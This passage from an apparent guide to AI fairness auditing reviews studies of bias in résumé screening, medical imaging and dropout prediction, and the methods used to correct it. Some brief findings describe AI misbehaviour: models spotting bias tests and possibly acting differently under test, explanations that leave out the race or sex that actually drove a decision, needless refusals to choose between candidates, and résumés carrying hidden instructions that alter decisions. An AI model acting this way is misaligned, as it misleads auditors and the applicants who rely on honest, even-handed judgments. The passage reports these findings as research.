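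Referrals for mental health care are harder to judge. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases of digestive illness, each in 34 versions. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. Compared with patients with no stated background, the odds of a referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients. If the usual chance of a referral is 20%, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises it to about 27%.

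Even if some of these groups have higher rates of depression, a doctor can ask the patient about their mood instead of guessing from their housing. A referral also isn't always a benefit, because it may lead doctors to treat a bowel disease as a psychological problem. The gaps are much smaller than the six- to sevenfold difference in the emergency cases, perhaps partly because they were measured against different baselines. Levartovsky and colleagues compared the models' answers with those the same models gave without background information, so a tendency to refer everyone too often would not count as a gap. They used one language model to write the cases, had two specialists check them, and didn't test other wordings of the instruction.

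### Whether the system picks the better candidate

The kind of lottery that Narayanan describes can pass a paired test, as it can other bias audits. Testers therefore also need to check the tool's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether language models choose the better-qualified candidate, without needing to know how anyone performed at work. They took 186 job descriptions and generated a résumé for each that met every requirement. They removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger candidate. A valid screener should always choose the stronger of two such candidates. The researchers also made pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different wording and different signs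 of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association. A valid screener should judge neither candidate in these pairs to be better.

The table shows results for six of the nine models. The ranges in the middle columns cover résumés written by two language models, and the last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the stronger candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
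|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

A test needs both equal and unequal pairs of candidates. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent on equal pairs, but it also declined to choose in many cases where one candidate was clearly better. For most of the nine models, over 80% of the mistakes on unequal pairs were refusals to choose. A refusal does less harm than picking the weaker candidate, as long as someone then reads both résumés.

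When the researchers forced the models to choose between equally matched people, some models picked White men least often, which is the same direction that Gao and colleagues found. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

The scores are probably optimistic, since the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés from Reddit. Real candidates are also usually harder to compare, because one may have more experience and another a better degree. A model that fails this test is unfit for screening, but passing it doesn't show that it can predict who will do the job well.

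### Scores, yes-or-no answers and rankings

The form of answer an employer asks for affects both validity and fairness. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They asked for six kinds of answer, including a yes or no, a score out of 100, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four.

When the researchers removed three required qualifications, every model's average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. But the share of "yes" answers fell in only two jobs for Nemotron-3-Ultra and five for MiniMax-M3. MiniMax shortlisted a software engineer every time, even when three required qualifications were missing. If a model shortlists nearly everyone, a paired test of its yes-or-no answers will find few differences, even if the names affect how it rates candidates. Testers should therefore include plenty of borderline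 candidates, and also compare scores if the system produces them.

All four models also chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the opposite in five other models, which slightly favoured the first candidate on a list. Testers should run each comparison in every order. If the Black candidate always comes first, for example, a preference for one position will look like a racial preference.

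Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant difference in scores. Still, for one surgeon's résumé with two qualifications removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70. The researchers chose such examples after seeing the scores, and other examples favoured the protected group, so they aren't evidence of caste bias. But an applicant receives one score, not an average, and a 40-point difference between two names makes that score unreliable. Repeating the same request several times would show how much of the difference is random.

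In the paper's test of American names, Nemotron showed 29 significant differences between groups defined by ethnicity and sex, while the other three models showed none. For the same surgeon's job, Nemotron gave Hispanic men's names a median score of 78 and South Asian women's names a median score of 85. The paper's summary, however, reports little or no bias in any model. The paper also shows that instructions hidden in a résumé can change a model's decision, so employers should test for that too.

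### When a test finds nothing

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the system is fair or that the test was too small. To tell which, testers can decide in advance how large a gap between groups would matter, then check whether the whole margin of error falls below it. Suppose an employer considers a gap of 1 percentage point acceptable. A measured gap of 0.3 points passes if the margin of error runs from −0.2 to 0.8 but is inconclusive if it runs from −1.5 to 2.1, though neither result is statistically significant.

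Vohra and Ravikiran used this method on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in hiring, lending and emergency care. They made 36 planned comparisons by race and sex and found no gap that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, they ruled out a penalty against Black candidates of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. For rankings in lending and emergency care, they couldn't rule out a penalty of 0.067 places, the size they were looking for.

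They also added artificial penalties of known size to some results and checked whether their analysis detected them. The analysis measured a penalty of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish penalties of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Any tester can run this check with little effort. If an analysis misses a bias that the tester added, it can't support a claim that the system has none.

Models may also treat an obvious test differently from real work. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one résumé under four names and later asked what the request was for. The models described it as a bias test 89% of the time, and they ranked all four candidates equally every time. They also ranked candidates equally when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical résumés rather than an attempt to look fair. Either way, such a test does not show how the model ranks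 real applicants.

The researchers solved this by giving each of the four candidates a different résumé and rotating the names, so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models then described the request as a bias test only 2% of the time, and never when they saw one candidate at a time. When the question was multiple choice, the rate for the four-candidate lists rose from 2% to 70%, but it was also 74% for lists with no racial contrast, so the open question is the better measure.

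Evidence is mixed on whether the wording of a system's instructions affects test results. Two rewordings made no difference to the racial gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, and Castleman and colleagues got similar results with three versions of their instructions. But the instruction did affect the results in the radiology test of GPT-5 and two other models, so an employer should also try a few other wordings, and test again if it changes the instruction or the model.

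Testing reworded instructions can also produce a false alarm. In Vohra and Ravikiran's first attempt, one new instruction seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They found that they had accidentally put the Black names on weaker résumés, and the gap vanished once they balanced the résumés. Testers should check that the groups have equal qualifications in every part of the data they analyse.

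### What matched pairs leave out

A name is an imperfect signal of race because it can also suggest a person's class, age or country of birth. A model that gives a lower score to an applicant named Lakisha may be doing so partly because it associates the name with poverty. The applicant is harmed either way, but the difference matters to a developer looking for the cause. Testers can help separate these effects by using many names from each group and matching them for how common they are and the class they suggest. A model may also fail to link a name to race, or respond differently to other clues, such as dialect, club membership or a stated disability. Testers should vary each of these separately, because a system that passes a test with names may still respond to the other clues.

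A system can treat every matched pair identically and still select groups at very different rates. Suppose a hiring system rejects everyone with a gap in employment and selects half of the other applicants. Ten of 100 men have a gap, and 30 of 100 women do, often because they were caring for children. The system selects 45 men and 35 women, an impact ratio of 0.78. A paired test that changes only the name won't detect this difference, because both versions of each résumé have the same employment history.

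Whether that is discrimination depends on whether the employment gap is relevant to the job, which a paired test can't determine. Before launch, the employer should also compare selection rates by group on a recent set of real applications. If the rates differ, the employer can remove or change one feature at a time, such as the employment gap, to see which one causes the difference, and then check whether the job requires that feature.

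## Reduce the disparities found

The right way to correct a gap between groups depends on its cause. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains that in medical imaging, different sources of bias may need different remedies, and that every correction method makes assumptions about the cause. For example, training on equal numbers of men and women won't help if doctors often missed the disease in women.

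To reduce disparities, developers can change the training data, how the model learns, or its outputs after training. Corrections made later in this process require less access to the model, but they can do less about the cause of the disparity.

### Changing the data before training

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others. Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and they list 500 people in group A and 200 in group B as good at the job. A model trained on these records will learn to favour group A, or any trait that signals it. To prevent this, developers give each record the weight

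weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Each record's weight is how common its combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Half of the people are in group A and 35% of everyone is good at the job, so good workers from group A would make up 17.5% of the records if group and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 17.5 / 25 = 0.7.

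| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, good at the job | 500 | 0.7 | 350 |
| Group A, not good | 500 | 1.3 | 650 |
| Group B, good at the job | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, not good | 800 | 0.81 | 650 |

After weighting, 35% of each group is good at the job, so guessing a person's group doesn't improve the model's predictions. Reweighting makes sense if the original difference came from skewed records. If the difference is real, the model will tend to score group A too low and group B too high, so its scores will no longer be calibrated. Reweighting also can't correct individual records, such as a manager's unfair rating of a good worker.

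Collecting better data can address the cause more directly. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, which uses a small sample to estimate how hard each group's data are for a model to learn. The result helps developers decide whether to collect more data from one group or choose another target. In claims data from 1,024 patients, this estimate differed significantly between high-risk Black and White patients when the target was medical cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. A hospital could therefore have spotted the problem with predicting cost before training a model.

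On chest X-rays, using AEquity to guide data collection reduced the gap in accuracy by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. Reductions like these can still leave large gaps. For Black patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, the bias in false negative rates fell by a third, or 19 percentage points, which implies that about 38 points remained. AEquity's developers ran these tests themselves.

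Choosing an ordinary model's training settings carefully can also work as well as applying a specialised correction. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared more than ten methods on seven image datasets, two of them of skin disease. Many of the corrections did not reliably outperform an ordinary model with well-chosen settings, so some published gains may come from comparing a correction with a poorly trained model.

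Data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of its images, did best. Accuracy for the worse-served group rose in six datasets and stayed the same in the seventh. By Tan and colleagues' figures, the accuracy gap between groups still grew slightly in five of the seven datasets because the better-served group improved more, though they call the result a consistent gain in fairness. A hospital might reasonably welcome that result, but an auditor who looked only at gaps would count it as a failure.

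### Changing how the model learns

A model normally learns by reducing its prediction errors. Developers can make it reduce a gap between groups as well by adding a penalty:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a smaller gap. If λ is 0.5, training can add up to 5 points of error to shrink the gap by 10 points. A strict version, called a constraint, sets a maximum gap. Developers must first choose which gap to penalise, such as the one in selection rates or in false negative rates. Penalties can be effective at reducing the chosen gap but make the model less accurate, sometimes even for the group they are meant to help.

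Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the main model's internal features. The main model learns to predict the outcome while making the adversary fail, so it has to discard information about the group. This can remove misleading shortcuts, but also useful medical information when the disease differs between groups.

In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) combined adversarial training with balanced sampling, which shows the model each group equally often. They tested the model on 1,000 X-rays, half from women and half showing pneumonia. A false positive here is a healthy patient classified as having pneumonia.

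| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia found, out of 250 cases | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False positives, out of 250 healthy patients | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |

The gap in false positives shrank from 18 patients to 6, mostly because the model raised more false alarms for men, while the gap in cases found grew from 5 to 14. Chance could explain much of the change because the numbers are small, and all the X-rays came from one dataset. Adversarial training alone nearly eliminated the difference in overall accuracy between the sexes, but combining it with a second correction only roughly halved the difference, so adding a second correction doesn't always help.

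Multicalibration aims to make scores calibrated for overlapping subgroups as well as for broad groups. Developers choose a large collection of overlapping subgroups and require, for every subgroup and every score s, that

|average outcome − s| ≤ α

among the subgroup's members who score about s. The tolerance α might be 3 percentage points. A program searches for a subgroup and score range that break this rule, corrects those scores, and searches again. If Black women over 50 with scores of about 30% have the outcome 40% of the time, it raises their scores by 10 points. Each correction reduces the average squared error by the share of people affected times the square of the correction. For 1% of people and 10 points, that is 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.0001. Because the error can't fall below zero, the search eventually ends.

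Developers can apply multicalibration during training or to the scores of a trained model. It requires enough records from each subgroup, and it matches scores to recorded outcomes even if the records are biased. It also doesn't make selection rates or error rates equal across groups.

### Changing the results afterwards

An organisation can set a separate score threshold for each group without changing the model. Suppose that at a threshold of 60, a hiring system selects 80 of 100 capable applicants from group A but only 60 of 100 from group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 52 might increase the number of capable applicants selected from that group to 80, which would achieve equal opportunity. It would also select more applicants from group B who can't do the job. The organisation has to know each applicant's group to use this method. Two people with the same score can also get different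 decisions, which US law restricts in hiring.

If one group's scores are wrong, recalibration is a better remedy. It replaces each score with the percentage of people in that group with that score who had the outcome. In Wisconsin, White students who scored about 35 and non-White students who scored about 60 both graduated at a rate of 80%, so recalibration would have changed both scores to 80.

Another method, called reject option classification, changes only uncertain decisions. For example, among people with scores between 40% and 60%, it might select everyone from the disadvantaged group and nobody from the other. Someone has to specify which group is disadvantaged.

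### Correcting a language model

Employers that use a closed language model can't change its training or internal workings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, notes that instructions are one of the few ways they can still correct its bias. The study tested an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender and judge only the skills, experience and achievements on the résumé.

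Instructions like this can work in a simple test and fail in more realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four anti-bias instructions on commercial and open models. When the models saw little more than a résumé, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. When the prompt also included Meta's name, location and description of its company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Deleting the description's statements about diversity did not remove these gaps.

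Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. An employer therefore can't detect this bias by reading the model's explanations. Newer models may behave differently, but an employer testing one should still include any company description the model will be given in use.

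Removing names from résumés gives a model less information about a candidate's group, but other details can still reveal it. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models they tested favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An employer could remove colleges too, but might lose relevant information about candidates' training. Anonymising résumés also does not change the effect of a rule that rejects everyone with an employment gap.

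With an open model, developers can change how it represents race or sex internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction u associated with race. They then changed each activation v as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

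Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 1 and 3, every activation moves to 2 along that direction and stays the same in all perpendicular directions. The method does the same for sex.

The method reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test and usually under 1, including when the candidate's college was the only hint of their race. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The study only compared Black candidates with White candidates and men with women, so it doesn't show that the method would work for age or disability.

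*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) got weaker results with a related method. The method reduced racial bias in simulated university admissions by 37% to 57% in the Gemma model and by 32% in the LLaMA model. It could fail when the researchers changed the wording of the request or stated the applicant's race directly. Developers therefore have to retest an internal correction whenever the task changes, just as they would an instruction.

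### Six corrections on college records

A college that buys a dropout-warning system usually can't retrain it, so it has to correct the system's output. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six such corrections with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The vendor's model was unavailable, so they built a similar one and treated it as if they couldn't look inside. They trained it on about half of the records, used a quarter to set up the corrections, and measured the results on the remaining 42,138.

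In this study, the positive prediction is that a student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student who gets that prediction and no offer of help. The college counts students as successful if they complete their programme in the time allowed, so "struggling" here includes students who transferred elsewhere.

The table shows the results for domestic and international students.

| Correction | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
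|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 92% | 44% | 56% |
| GetFair: one new cutoff for everyone | 79% | 92% | 50% | 56% |
| Decoupled Classifiers: a separate adjustment for each group | 76% | 92% | 44% | 56% |
| Reject Option: changes borderline predictions | 71% | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| MBS: changes predictions with high "bias scores" | 76% | 91% | 44% | 55% |
| Bias Mitigation: changes predictions that seem to depend on group | 76% | 96% | 44% | 77% |
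| GBCP: separate cutoffs for equal rates | 47% | 44% | 16% | 9% |

The corrections changed the disparities but did not consistently reduce them. GetFair narrowed the gap between the two groups by missing more struggling domestic students. Reject Option and Bias Mitigation raised the predicted success rate of international students, which was already the higher of the two, because the researchers' versions of these methods treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. Bias Mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the published rates imply that about four in five of these students were actually struggling.

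When the researchers instead defined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower predicted success rate, Reject Option reduced the gap in predicted success from 16 percentage points to 9, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%. Bias Mitigation changed nothing. The better definition is also questionable here, because a student predicted to succeed loses the chance of support. A college should first decide whether it wants more students from a group to avoid the label or more to receive help.

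MBS had little effect on the disparity between domestic and international students, but a large effect on the one between women and men. It correctly predicted success for more than 99% of the women and men who succeeded, which nearly eliminated the gap between them. It did this by predicting success for almost everyone, so the share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. A college that tracked only the predictions for successful students would see an improvement while fewer students got help, which McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre".

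GBCP found most struggling students because it flagged about half of all students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. GBCP flagged this many because the researchers set the predicted success rate at 50% for every group. Setting it at 82%, the overall rate before correction, would also have made the groups equal, without increasing the number of students flagged.

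The exact figures may not apply to a real vendor's model or to another college. The researchers had to adapt several of the methods, so some failures may come from their versions. The study covered age, gender and residency but not race or disability. Only 42 students in the final test had no recorded gender or a gender other than male or female. Still, another college could easily repeat any of these failures, especially if a product applies a correction without showing which group it treats as disadvantaged.

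### Corrections that fail at another hospital

Hospitals face a further problem when they buy a model that its developer has already corrected. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five correction methods. On other images from the same hospital, several corrections greatly reduced the gaps between patient groups with little loss of overall accuracy. When ordinary models checked for an enlarged heart, for example, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some corrected models closed this gap.

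The researchers then tested the models on images from other sites. Accuracy in Boston was a good guide to accuracy at the new sites, but fairness often was not. They compared fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of a finding and a patient trait. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

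A model that is fair at one site can become unfair at another because the move affects one group more than another. At Stanford, a model trained there wrongly declared sick patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. When researchers tested it in Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of about 3 points. Differences in equipment, patients or record-keeping could have this kind of effect.

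Adversarial training led to the smallest average gaps at new sites. Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about patients' age, sex and race also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The size of this advantage is less certain than the paper's p-values suggest, because the researchers probably calculated them from resamples of the same 42 settings, as in the CheXzero study.

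Newer studies support removing demographic information in some cases, but they don't solve the problem of new sites. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, mathematically erased signs of sex, race and age from the features of existing X-ray models. This reduced the gaps between age groups in how often the models classified sick patients as healthy. But they used the test patients' records to work out what to erase, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on new patients. The erasure also did not make it harder to tell whose X-rays were in the training data, so it is not a privacy measure.

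*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It replaced the last layer of an X-ray model with a different type of classifier and added active learning, in which the model helps select new examples to learn from. This combination reduced bias by sex, age and race more than the other methods tested, both on the original data and on data from another hospital. But the study used only two American datasets, which is too few to show that such corrections usually carry over to new data.

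Retraining at the new site may not be enough either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* took a model that predicts prolonged opioid use and tested it in an outside health system. Retraining improved overall accuracy, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients and some other groups. A hospital therefore needs to check a corrected model on its own patients, just as it would any other model.

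### Searching for an equally accurate model

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity by choosing a different model that is equally accurate. Two models may each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, but one may wrongly reject mostly women while the other's mistakes affect women and men equally. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives almost always exist and that companies should look for them. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that a person suing in a US disparate impact case can win by showing that an alternative would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity.

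A developer could train 200 models with different random starting points, features and settings, and discard those that are noticeably less accurate. It could then measure each remaining model's gap in selection rates between groups, on records it had not used for training, and choose the model with the smallest gap. Because that model was chosen from so many, its results will be partly due to luck, so the developer should measure its accuracy and gap again on a third set of records.

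Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show why good results on old records aren't enough in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A rule could select exactly the qualified people in an employer's old records and then select every new applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity among the new applicants, but the employer couldn't use it. They conclude that courts must also judge whether an alternative is reasonable and likely to work on future applicants.

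They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can require an impractical amount of computation. Finding a better one is much easier. In their experiments, randomly generating alternatives sometimes reduced disparity on new data without reducing accuracy. The difficulty of finding the best model therefore doesn't excuse a company from searching for a better one.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the search for a less discriminatory model as a stopping problem, in which a company should continue while the expected reduction in disparity justifies training another model. If every model comes from the same random process, the chance that the next one has a smaller disparity than the best of the first n is 1/(n + 1). After 99 models, that chance is 1%, and any improvement may be tiny.

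The search can't fix a problem with the target or the data when all the models share them, as they usually do. For example, training thousands of models to predict medical costs would not have produced one that predicted illness.

### What owners and buyers can do

An organisation that owns its model should begin with the cause of the disparity. An organisation that buys its model has fewer options. McConvey and colleagues report that vendors' contracts generally forbid customers from inspecting or changing the model. Simple methods of searching for a less discriminatory model also require either the model itself or much of its training data.

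| Cause of the disparity | What an owner can do | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The target understates one group's need or ability | Train on a better target | Ask the vendor to change the target, or stop using the score for that decision |
| The data contain too few people from a group | Collect more examples, then try augmentation or reweighting | Offer the vendor local records for retraining, and assess that group another way until it improves |
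| The model relies on something the job doesn't require | Remove it and search for an equally accurate model | Leave it out of the input, if the product allows this |
| The scores are miscalibrated for one group | Use multicalibration, or recalibrate each group | Recalibrate the scores on local results, if it has enough of them |
| A language model reacts to race or sex | Change its internal representations | Remove revealing details and test instructions on realistic cases |

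Buyers have the most influence before they sign. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose who is in the training data and which features the model uses, allow regular audits, and give the buyer a remedy if disparities exceed an agreed limit. They also recommend giving buyers the right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. A single college may have little bargaining power, and audit rights are of little use without staff who can carry out an audit. Several colleges could negotiate together and share an auditor.

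After buying a system, an organisation can still adjust the cutoff for everyone or limit what the score is used for. For example, a college could use the score to offer extra help while letting any student ask for that help. Before correcting the results, the college should count how many students in each group would gain or lose help and check that its staff could handle the new number of cases.

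## Weigh what fairness measures cost and who pays

A correction that gives some people a better chance of an interview, a scan or a tutor may give others a worse one. In the earlier hiring example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 200 of the 1,000 from group B are qualified. The system selects 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, and 560 of those 700 are qualified. Suppose the employer still interviews 700 people but takes the 350 with the highest scores from each group.

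The drop in qualified interviewees depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose two-thirds of the 150 people in group A who lose their places are qualified, compared with one-sixth of the 150 people in group B who gain places. The employer then interviews 100 fewer qualified people from group A and 25 more from group B, so the total number of qualified people interviewed falls from 560 to 485. The share of qualified people who get an interview falls from 80% to 60% in group A and rises from 80% to 92.5% in group B.

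With this change, the employer interviews fewer qualified people, and 100 qualified people in group A lose an interview. But these counts rely on the employer's records of who is qualified. If the records are wrong about 75 of the 125 apparently unqualified people who gain interviews, the employer interviews as many qualified people as before.

Who bears the burden of a fairness measure also depends on the setting. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a mortgage lender bears the cost of making its own lending fairer. In criminal justice, the usual argument is that fairness measures harm society, because they lead courts to release more people who go on to reoffend.

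### How much accuracy a correction costs

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested separate cutoffs for each group on data from lending, healthcare, education and other fields. The results depended on the model and the data. Separate cutoffs narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in three out of four cases where it had been less than 5. An organisation may therefore do harm by correcting a system that already selects groups at nearly equal rates.

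Some corrections make a model fairer with little loss of accuracy. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) adjusted models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. A false negative is a patient who needed a bed but whom the model expected to go home. Using records of 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital, they reduced the average false negative rate across groups defined by race and gender from 14.2% to 12.5%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. At a children's hospital, the improvement was smaller and one measure of precision fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64.

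Making a poor system fairer can also make it more accurate. US counties tax homes on their estimated value, and because their estimates use little data, they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) used data on 26 million sales to simulate giving the valuation models more details about each property. This usually made the estimates more accurate, and in over 99% of those cases it also made the tax fairer to owners of cheap homes.

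A system is on what economists call the Pareto frontier when neither its fairness nor its accuracy can improve without reducing the other. A system below the frontier can improve on both, so an organisation should look for better data or a better model before it gives up some of either.

### Why a more accurate model leaves less unfairness to distribute

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove an equation that links accuracy to two of the goals that conflict when base rates differ. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

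calibration gap + error gap = mean squared error × [P(group A given Y = 1) − P(group A given Y = 0)]

The calibration gap is the difference in outcomes between people in groups A and B who have the same score. The error gap is the difference in scores between people in the two groups who have the same outcome. Both are weighted averages. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

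The hiring example shows where the budget comes from.

1. In group A, 50% of people are qualified, and in group B 20% are, a gap of 30 points. A perfect score would be 1 for every qualified person and 0 for everyone else, and would reproduce this gap exactly.

2. The real system only sorts people into selected and rejected. Of those selected, 80% are qualified, and of those rejected, 10.8% are. If everyone gets the percentage for their category as a score, the average is 45.4% in group A and 24.6% in group B, a gap of 20.8 points.

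3. The missing 9.2 points are the calibration gap. Rejected people all have the same score, but 20% of those in group A are qualified, compared with 5% in group B.

4. Of the 20.8 points, 14.4 arise because qualified people score higher and group A has more of them. The other 6.4 points are the error gap, because the system wrongly selects 20% of unqualified people in group A and only 5% in group B.

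The two gaps add up to 15.6 points. A correction can shift points from one gap to the other, but only better predictions can reduce the total. On Elzayn and Goldin's scale, which divides these points by four when the groups are the same size, the total is 0.039.

| | One cutoff | 350 from each group | A more accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 560 | 485 | 630 |
| Qualified people found, A and B | 80% and 80% | 60% and 92.5% | 90% and 90% |
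| False positive rate, A and B | 20% and 5% | 10% and 21% | 10% and 2.5% |
| Qualified share of those selected, A and B | 80% and 80% | 86% and 53% | 90% and 90% |
| Selection rate, A and B | 50% and 20% | 35% and 35% | 50% and 20% |
| Unfairness budget | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.021 |

Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in the COMPAS records. Total unfairness fell as they gave their models more information, while corrections that improved one fairness measure tended to worsen another and increase the total. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a similar trade-off in X-ray models. Models with smaller error gaps had larger calibration gaps, with a correlation of −0.85 for gaps between age groups and −0.64 for gaps between racial groups.

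The budget doesn't include selection rates, so the more accurate system in the table doesn't help an employer who wants those rates to match. The budget is also a net figure, so gaps with opposite signs partly cancel out. With 350 people from each group, for example, the calibration gap is 0.075 and the error gap is −0.021, because the errors now favour group B. The link to accuracy holds for yes-or-no outcomes, but when a model predicts an amount, such as a cost or a grade, greater accuracy can increase the budget.

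*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) seems to prove that equality across groups lowers overall performance whenever some uncertainty is unavoidable. This is compatible with the previous result because the tradeoff applies once developers have the best model they can build. Replacing a worse model with a better one can still reduce both errors and unfairness.

### Closing a gap by serving one group worse

A gap between groups can also close because the better-served group does worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down when the loss doesn't help the other group. They describe a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in White patients. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 cases in White patients and 70 of 100 in Black patients. The hospital can treat more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which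 might raise the 70 to 80 but would also lead to some unnecessary scans. If it can't raise the number further, it can still equalise the rates by relabelling some White patients as low-risk until the system misses ten more of their cancers, but this doesn't help any Black patients.

Correction software changes predictions in both groups because it is designed to equalize results with the smallest loss of accuracy, and changing uncertain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy less than changing confident ones in a single group. Standard reports show only the size of the gap between groups, so nobody sees this loss. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), three methods equalized error rates across ethnic groups only by making the model worse for every group.

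Levelling down can also happen outside medicine. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as jobs and housing, to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the balance but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

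With ordinary records, fairness corrections usually shift selections from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight corrections on 44 prediction tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose substantially in 38% to 84% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell substantially in 31% to 63%. Applying a correction only to the disadvantaged group avoided this loss and raised the overall selection rate by an average of 1 percentage point. An employer can do this when choosing whom to interview, because it can add interviews, but not when filling a fixed number of jobs.

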